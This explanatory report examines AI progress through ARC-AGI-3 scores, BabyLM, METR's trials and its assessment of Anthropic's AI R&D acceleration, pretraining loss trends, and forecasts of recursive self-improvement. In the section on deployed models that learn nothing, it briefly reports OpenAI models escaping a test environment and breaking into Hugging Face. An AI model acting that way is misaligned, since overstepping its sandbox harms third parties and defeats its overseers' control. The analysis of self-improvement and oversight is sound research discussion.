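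Time horizons partly test the objection because they measure AI performance by how long tasks take people. If people and machines had nothing in common, the time a task takes people would not predict how hard it is for AI. Fithian's curve shows that it does for software tasks, except those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. But GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some tasks and consistently fails at others of similar length, so the time a task takes people leaves much of its difficulty for AI unexplained.

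Anyone can average the results of several tests into a single score, but the ranking may then depend on the weights, and no experiment can determine which weights are correct. If a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 50 in office work, and a person scores 40 and 80, the machine leads by 72.5 to 60 with equal weights. If office work counts for three-quarters of the score, the person leads by 70 to about 61.

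This is a serious problem for claims that AI is "at human level" or "most of the way there". It does not affect the claim that AI beats people at everything, because an AI that did so would come out ahead under any weights. Good's ultraintelligent machine is one example, since it surpasses people at everything by definition.

### How much depends on the definition

The philosophical blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes Chen and his co-authors for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable. The distinction matters because "AGI" has also long meant a machine that could do people's work across the board, and the results of Epoch's trial and METR's open-ended tasks are evidence against current models meeting that definition. Critics mostly accept that a model can attempt nearly any intellectual task in words, and do many of them at expert level,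 but dispute what to call this ability. The evidence therefore supports the view that AI is already general in the breadth of tasks it can attempt, but cannot yet do the full range of intellectual work.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about which standard to use, and no test can settle that. Evaluators can compare a machine with a single person, who has large gaps in ability, or with a whole workforce, which has few, and they can judge it by its average ability or its worst. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, warned that companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail, while researchers disagreed about whether the term meant anything coherent. A law or contract that depends on AGI would be safer if it specified the tasks and the pass mark.

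## Experiments comparing how machines and people learn

Someone who claims that machines learn faster than people may be comparing clock time, the amount of experience a learner needs, whether learning continues after training, or how easily one learner's skill can be copied to another. Machines are far ahead on clock time and copying. People become competent with much less experience and keep learning all their lives, but experiments in 2026 weakened both advantages.

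### Clock time and practice

The best-known case of fast machine learning is AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, and improved by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess engine already much stronger than any person, after four hours of training. The full training took nine hours, while people who become grandmasters typically need about ten years.

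AlphaZero played about 44 million games in those nine hours. A very dedicated player who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so AlphaZero had roughly 240 times as much practice.

Using about 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games in parallel also greatly shortened its training time. One such chip would have needed about five years to play them all. People can also practise chess at the same time as each other, but they can't pool their games in one brain.

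Machines can sometimes learn a task with about as much practice as people get. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues gave their program two hours of play on each of 26 video games. Its median score was 109% of the score of human testers who had practised for about as long. The program learned to predict how each move would affect the game, and used those predictions to plan. An earlier program had needed about 500 times as much play to do similarly well.

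### The words a child hears

The gap in experience is much larger for language. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the early teens, while developers typically train large language models on trillions. A model trained on ten trillion words receives at least 100,000 times as many as the child. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 76,000 years to read that much.

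The BabyLM Challenge, which started in 2023, tests how much of that text is necessary by having researchers compete to train the best language model on a child-sized amount. Its two main tracks allow fewer than 10 million and fewer than 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, 2026). Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that, on the challenge's tests, the winners of the first round outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help.

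The result is narrow because many of the tests concern grammar, such as choosing the correct sentence from a pair, and a model can pass them without being able to hold a conversation or explain a contract. The best early entries also trained on the same text repeatedly, in some cases hundreds of times, so the organisers limited later entrants to ten passes. In the 2024 round, models that used more computation in training tended to score higher under the same word limit. Extra computation can therefore partly make up for missing text.

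The ratio of 100,000 is also a little unfair to machines. A large model trains on trillions of words, but it learns law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages as well as grammar, and no child learns all of that. A child also gets a great deal of information from seeing, touching and being corrected, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Even so, a teenager can hold a sensible conversation, while a model trained on as much language as the teenager has heard falls far short of that.

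### Why one trained model can run as many

A trained network is a file of numbers that is easy to copy, and the copy has exactly the same skills as the original. The open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, has 176 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits each. A fast office network could transfer them in about five minutes.

A single copy of a model can handle many conversations at once, each with its own working memory, because the weights stay fixed in use. When demand rises, the company loads the same file onto more chips. Running ten thousand instances takes far more computing power than running one but no extra training, whereas every human grandmaster needs ten years of training.

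Identical copies also share the same weaknesses, so if one makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. What an instance works out in one conversation stays there unless somebody stores it and passes it on.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 tests how much experience a trained system needs when it meets something new. It is the third in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, on the view that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than the skills it already has. The first two versions were puzzles in which the solver inferred a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The third has 135 small games (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

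The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to try things and watch what changes to work out what the objects do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

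The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the system needs a, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small allowance for doing better than people. The foundation stops a run at five times the human figure, so if a person needs ten actions, the run stops at fifty.

| Actions the system takes | Score for the level |
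|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| More than 50 | 0%, because the run has stopped |

Later levels count for more in a game's total score. Under ARC Prize's scoring rules, reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a system can reason for any length of time between moves.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Any level finished within the limit earns at least 4%, so the model finished at most about an eighth of the test, with later levels weighted more heavily. Two newer models scored below 1% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* and a news report by Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, show that scores then rose very quickly.

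| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the two setups change

The two setups use the same games and the same model weights, but differ in what the model can remember from one move to the next. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. In the adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", the model keeps its hidden reasoning between moves, and software condenses the older parts of a long game instead of cutting them off.

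OpenAI had argued for these features in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The company said that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that memory was GPT-6 Astra's main obstacle in the standard setup. It scored between 17.5% and 62.7% there, depending on how much it reasoned before each move. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning off, and used about half as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the games it solved in both setups.

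The adapted setup is fairer for comparing models with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and so played under similar conditions. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same simple interface. On the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. The model kept track of the games in its own shorthand, in which a line such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded the next steps of a plan.

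### How good the human players were

The human baseline comes from 458 members of the public, who played in person in San Francisco and had one attempt at each game. At least two people solved each game, usually out of about ten who tried, and on that basis ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve 100% of the games. The same page lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, and people finished 145 of those attempts (42%).

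The forum user momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, accused the foundation of choosing its measures to make people look good and AI look bad. The complaint is fair about the human baseline, which for each level is the median among people who finished it. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player, and an average member of the public would score lower. But a demanding baseline can't explain why models finished so few levels in March. It also makes the autumn results more impressive, because the best systems beat the typical successful player.

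The test's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, unlike most jobs. The test also doesn't account for cost. GPT-6 Astra's run, which scored 99.9%, cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they completed. Nor do action counts show whether people and models learn in the same way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) approaches that question by recording people as they think aloud during the games, for comparison with the models' written reasoning.

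Prior experience is a harder problem. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar games, and the foundation suspects something like this happened with its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' code for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that code. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

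Human players also bring experience, including decades of handling objects and often years of playing video games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much new experience a learner needs beyond what it already knows. The best systems now need less than a typical successful player. But they acquired that ability from far more text than any person could read, so their advantage in a new game doesn't make them more efficient learners overall.

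### The objection that deployed models learn nothing

Altman said in July 2026 that the world was already in the singularity. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that today's models can't learn while running, let alone make themselves smarter. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Riemer and Peter wrote that the model was identical before and after the break-in and had "learned nothing from what it did." Making it smarter would take another training run, with tens of thousands of chips and new data selected by people. They accepted that AI helps improve AI systems, but said people start every round of improvement.

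GPT-6 Astra's weights didn't change while it played, so whether it learned depends on what "learn" means. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, and in that sense GPT-6 Astra didn't learn. But if learning means getting better at something through experience, it learned in every game it won, because it discovered the rules on early levels and applied them on later ones.

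That kind of learning is temporary unless the system stores the results. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that tests guesses about a game in short bursts of moves, then saves to files the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any programs it can reuse. It can still read these files after the original conversation has grown too long to keep. The system scored 75.6% on the competition's public leaderboard while running on a single graphics card, without any training on the test games.

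In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had their models write each game's rules as a program and check the program's predictions against what happened in the game. They report a score of about 99% on the public games, again without changing the models' weights. The public games are a weak test because anyone can study them in advance, but the result shows how much the software around a model can matter.

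Written notes can substitute for learning when the material is rules and facts, but a skill such as judging whether a client is about to leave is hard to write down. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that notes leave out a lot of useful information even in simple games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it had to rely on notes and 99.9% when it could also keep its reasoning.

Retraining is another way for experience to last. ARC Prize's results include four generations of OpenAI models between 9 July and 17 November 2026, about six weeks apart on average. Each model's weights stayed fixed in use, but users who moved to the latest version got new weights every month or two. These dates don't show how much any model learned from its predecessor's work, but developers can train a model on records of that work. Frieder's system records its agents' actions so that they can be used for training. OpenAI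 could use records of the Hugging Face break-in in the same way, for instance to train a successor not to repeat it.

### Weights that change in use

Some experimental systems already change their weights while in use. In the 2024 ARC Prize competition, the leading method trained a model further on the examples in each new puzzle before it answered, which raised the record on the first ARC test to 53.5%. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from only about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples in the test puzzles but not their answers, and scored 44%. So neural networks don't require fixed weights, and companies choose to fix them in their products. However, these experimental systems solve only one kind of puzzle.

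General assistants are harder to update because training on new material tends to damage what a network already knows. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning is the attempt to avoid it. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on unrelated questions. Retraining all the weights cut its score on those questions by 89%. Updating only a small set of memory entries closely tied to the new facts taught it just as much but cut the score by 11%. Even an 11% loss would soon add up if it recurred with every new lesson.

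Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own study material about a passage and then train on it. Without access to the passage, the model then answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. It tended to forget earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

Companies are now trying to turn such research into products. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the start-up Noeri as saying that most AI is "trained once and then frozen" and that its own systems will keep learning after deployment. The first claim agrees with Riemer and Peter, and the second describes the company's goals.

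Even if continual learning remains difficult, fixed weights don't rule out recursive self-improvement, because each improved system can be a new model with new weights. Riemer and Peter's point that people start every round of improvement is more relevant, but how strong it is depends on how much of the work in each round people still do.

Fixed weights matter more to whether AI can replace an employee, who is usually worth more after a year in the job. They also let a company serve every customer with copies of one file. If each customer's assistant changed its own weights, the company would have to store and test millions of different models. It could try to merge what they learned into a single model, much as AlphaZero combined the games from 5,000 chips. But office work rarely produces a clear result to learn from, as every chess game does.

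## Evidence from AI laboratories on whether AI speeds up its own development

People still start every round of AI improvement, but AI does a growing share of the work. The cleanest way to measure how much time this saves is to choose at random which tasks people may use AI for. In the best-known experiment of this kind, run in early 2025, AI slowed people down.

### Trials with software developers

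*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is a METR study of 16 developers who had worked on the same open-source project for an average of five years. They listed 246 real jobs, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which AI can inflate by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. Here AI could not inflate the number of jobs, because the developers defined them before the toss.

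The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI than without it. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. Their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies consists of employees' estimates.

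METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and estimated that developers worked at 1.04 to 1.2 times normal speed, the range the AI Futures Project drew on. AI enthusiasts were reluctant to take part, which lowered the estimates. According to METR (2026), some developers who did take part lowered them further by holding back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. In a progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models probably do make developers faster, but that this kind of trial had become an unreliable way to measure by how much.

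METR (2026) then ran a survey with separate questions about speed and value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to draw 50 charts in an hour, and each would take an hour by hand. The researcher is drawing charts 50 times as fast, but without AI would have drawn only the three that mattered. The gain is therefore two hours saved, plus whatever the other 47 charts are worth.

Records from software teams suggest another drawback. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers still produced more with AI in May 2026, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster than output.

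### Anthropic's figures on code and research

Anthropic has published more than most companies about how much of its own work AI does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported the 80% figure for the middle of 2026. In a securities filing that October, Anthropic said Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September. It also said that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, and that engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

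The share of research that AI leads is a more informative measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* recommends that AI companies report three measures: this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) brought this result to a wider audience in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised what Claude led. Claude wrote most of the code but led only about a quarter of the work, so it must also have done a great deal of work in projects that people led.

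A model that rates the work of similar models may be too generous about what counts as leading. If it is equally generous every month, the 26% is too high but the rise is real. A rise this large would be hard to explain by bias alone, unless Anthropic changed the rater. The company plans to let outside evaluators check such figures.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing one step well is easier than planning a project, but day-to-day research consists largely of such choices.

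Anthropic's early estimates of the overall effect rested on weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, the company relied partly on a staff survey to argue that the danger from AI automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

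In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public wording was correct, but "about twice as fast" would have been more informative.

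### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff had seen the private version because they were working inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most thorough outside study of whether AI speeds up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

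The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
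| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last row raises doubts about the headline figure. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

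Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. The internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data quite closely matched both a jump at Mythos and faster progress afterward, at 1.63 times the earlier pace.

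METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models is not the explanation. That does not clearly rule out Tadepalli's suspicion that researchers had received more computing power for experiments.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to describe what was missing. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not settle the matter.

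In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's models may have started improving faster in late 2025 because of a change in training rather than help from AI research assistants. OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that favours high-scoring attempts. Epoch AI dates the industry-wide speedup to April 2024 and estimates it at 90%. Nobody attributed that earlier speedup to AI research assistants, which were not yet good enough, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning later.

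This could well explain how Anthropic's acceleration started, and it is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. METR disagrees about why the faster pace has lasted, but its reasons are in the redacted evidence. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI was the cause.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The estimate of "about twice" had a formal consequence under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. The policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions in the July 2026 version.

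1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it, but agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

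Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then said in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met it. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Under the policy, an expectation is enough, so Anthropic could say it had met the threshold without accepting that its present models had already doubled the pace. METR's estimate and the company's August report differ on that point.

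### Why twice the code is not twice the progress

Anthropic's engineers contribute 45 times as much code as in 2024, and its models improve perhaps twice as fast. Both figures can be right, because several steps separate writing code from improving a model. The calculation below uses illustrative shares and starts by assuming that AI halves the time a researcher needs to write code.

1. **From code to research.** If writing code used to fill half the researcher's week, the same week's work now takes three-quarters of a week. The researcher is 1.33 times as fast.
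2. **From research to better algorithms.** Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If thought and computing power matter equally and the computing power is fixed, algorithms improve in proportion to the square root of the researchers' speed, or 1.15 times as fast.
3. **From better algorithms to better models.** Models also improve because developers train them with more computing power. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, the total pace is 1.1 times what it was.

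By this calculation, doubling coding speed would make progress about 10% faster. If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would work twice as fast, but progress would be only 28% faster. The calculation leaves out some benefits, such as more efficient code that reduces the computing each experiment needs. Even so, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must also be helping to design experiments, run them and decide what to try next.

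Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from a doubled pace of AI progress and inferring how much AI must be helping researchers. The answer depends on how much of progress comes from better algorithms.

| Share of progress from algorithms | Algorithms must improve | Researchers must work |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times as fast | 9 times as fast |
| 67% | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times as fast |
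| 80% | 2.25 times as fast | 5.1 times as fast |
| 100% | 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast |

Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, though she stresses that this is very uncertain. Reaching it would require every researcher to do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and reading, which demands far more than having a team of ten.

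Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, and Cotra finds their agreement striking. But the developers in METR's trial also agreed with one another, and they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. OpenAI's staff were asked a differently worded question, and their answers implied a speed-up of only 1.3 times. If the true figure were near 1.3, most of Anthropic's acceleration would have some other cause.

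*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports the lower rows of the table. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders' estimates have typically been too high. If algorithms matter this much, researchers need less help from AI to double the pace, and a feedback loop in software alone could speed up progress more. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the experiments behind a model may have used a lot of it even if the final training run did not.

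### What pretraining loss measures

Benchmarks can't measure further progress once models score near 100%, so researchers also track pretraining loss, which has no such ceiling. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss is the average of –ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 1.39 (ln 4) if p is always a quarter, and about 0.69 (ln 2) if p is always a half. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is a more intuitive form of the same measure. In these examples it is 4 and 2, as if the model were choosing among four or two equally likely tokens.

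On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, this means perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. By this fit, loss fell more in the nine months after February than it had from GPT-3.5 until then. Standard scaling laws, under which each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

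The "seven times faster" figure is based on loss, so it does not show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving overall. Loss covers only pretraining, and much of what makes a model useful comes from the reinforcement learning afterwards. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable.

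The factor of seven is so large partly because the earlier pace was so slow. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an ordinary explanation for both the slow pace and the speedup. In this account, OpenAI had failed for about two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it fixed the problem around March 2026, it benefited from two years of human research at once, then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat", and it fits the timing. If it is correct, the fall in loss will slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog of research, whereas an acceleration driven by AI would continue.

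Flaws in the measurement may also partly explain the shape of the curve. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the average loss per token. The sample of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and the 2024 change in tokenization cannot easily explain a break in 2026.

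Capability indexes show no matching break. To explain this, METR suggested in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Under this still unconfirmed hypothesis, a model that predicts text better may gain less from longer reasoning, so its overall scores would hide the improvement in pretraining.

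### Why one doubling is not an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion requires the pace of AI progress to keep rising. If a company's models went from gaining 15 points a year on a capability index to gaining 30, that single increase would not be enough.

| | Year before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubles once | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| The pace doubles every year | 15 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

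The rows are identical up to the end of the first year, and METR's comparison covers about one year. The 2024 change was of the first kind. Progress became almost twice as fast and then continued at roughly that pace.

However, the first row would also be remarkable if AI were the cause. As Cotra points out, each improvement takes more work to find than the last, and the human workforce grows only at about its old rate. AI's contribution would therefore have to grow every year just to keep the pace at 30. In the growth model, the outcome depends on whether better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining improvements get harder.

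Several kinds of data could show which row is right.

- **More periods.** If METR repeated its assessment every six months on comparable tests and found factors of 2, 3 and 4.5, that would be strong evidence of compounding. Factors of 2, 2 and 2 would be evidence against it.
- **Inputs as well as results.** A rising pace proves little about feedback if computing power for experiments rose just as fast. Companies would have to publish that figure, and the number of researchers, for the same periods.
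- **A trial inside a company.** Anthropic could give randomly chosen teams last year's models for a month and compare their progress. This would be expensive in lost research, but it would measure AI's contribution without relying on anyone's opinion.
- **Work that is hard to check.** Epoch AI warns that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. A research programme includes many of those.
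- **Loss records from several companies.** A faster fall at OpenAI alone would fit gw's explanation. Similar breaks at companies that had no backlog would not. Kaplan has now published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### Whether full self-improvement is near

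The Decoder reported on three scenarios that Anthropic published in June. In the last, AI trains its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. People who think this is close rely mainly on trends. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's figures on AI-led research and projected that Claude would lead most of the work by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Cotra wrote that simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Pachocki expects that AI could contribute to a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

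Recent forecasting errors also support this side. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, as Mowshowitz notes. METR's central estimate is well above that range, though its lowest alternative analysis gave 1.1.

But the extrapolations are fragile, because Anthropic's two figures, 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August, don't show what curve progress will follow. On a straight line, Claude would lead half of the research by February 2027 and all of it by February 2028. On an S-shaped curve, its share would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Todd's date for near-full automation, the end of 2027, falls between the dates from the two curves, but his date for Claude leading most of the work, mid-2027, is later than both. The work that Claude took over first was presumably the easiest to hand over, so the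 rest may go more slowly.

Sceptics can also accept that AI has sped up research but doubt that it can run the whole process. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, while a company that wanted to remove people from the process would need AI to choose the goals, notice misleading results and decide which expensive training run to start. Anthropic's test of next steps is encouraging about AI's ability to notice misleading results, but 64% on single choices doesn't show that it can run projects unsupervised. The absence of an obvious bottleneck is also weak evidence that AI could run the whole process, because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding and a bottleneck often becomes visible only after the work around it has sped up.

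Computing power is the most likely limit, and Kaplan's remark suggests that Anthropic is already constrained by it. The evidence makes full self-improvement in 2027 a serious possibility, but the forecast depends on the acceleration continuing through the parts of research where AI has been tested least.

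## Cases in which AI results ran ahead of human understanding

AI results can become too hard for people to understand long before AI can improve itself without help. Go and chess programs began producing such results years ago. In November 2026, mathematicians received a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in their field, and nobody could fully explain it.

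### Predicting a smarter mind

Vinge believed people could not predict minds smarter than their own. He defended his views in September 1998 in a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised on the Extropians email list, a forum for futurists. There he made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", which leaves room for some prediction.

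Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, took up the popular comparison that posthuman minds are to people as people are to insects. He wrote that a butterfly knows nothing of human thought but avoids large animals, and so correctly predicts the one thing about people that matters to it. People might likewise reach a few simple, true conclusions about minds far beyond their own. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution could be an example.

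Yudkowsky later made a similar point with chess. An ordinary player can confidently predict that Kasparov will win without being able to predict his next move, since anyone who could predict his moves would play as well as he does. The rating formula gives a player with a 400-point lead expected odds of ten to one without using any information about moves.

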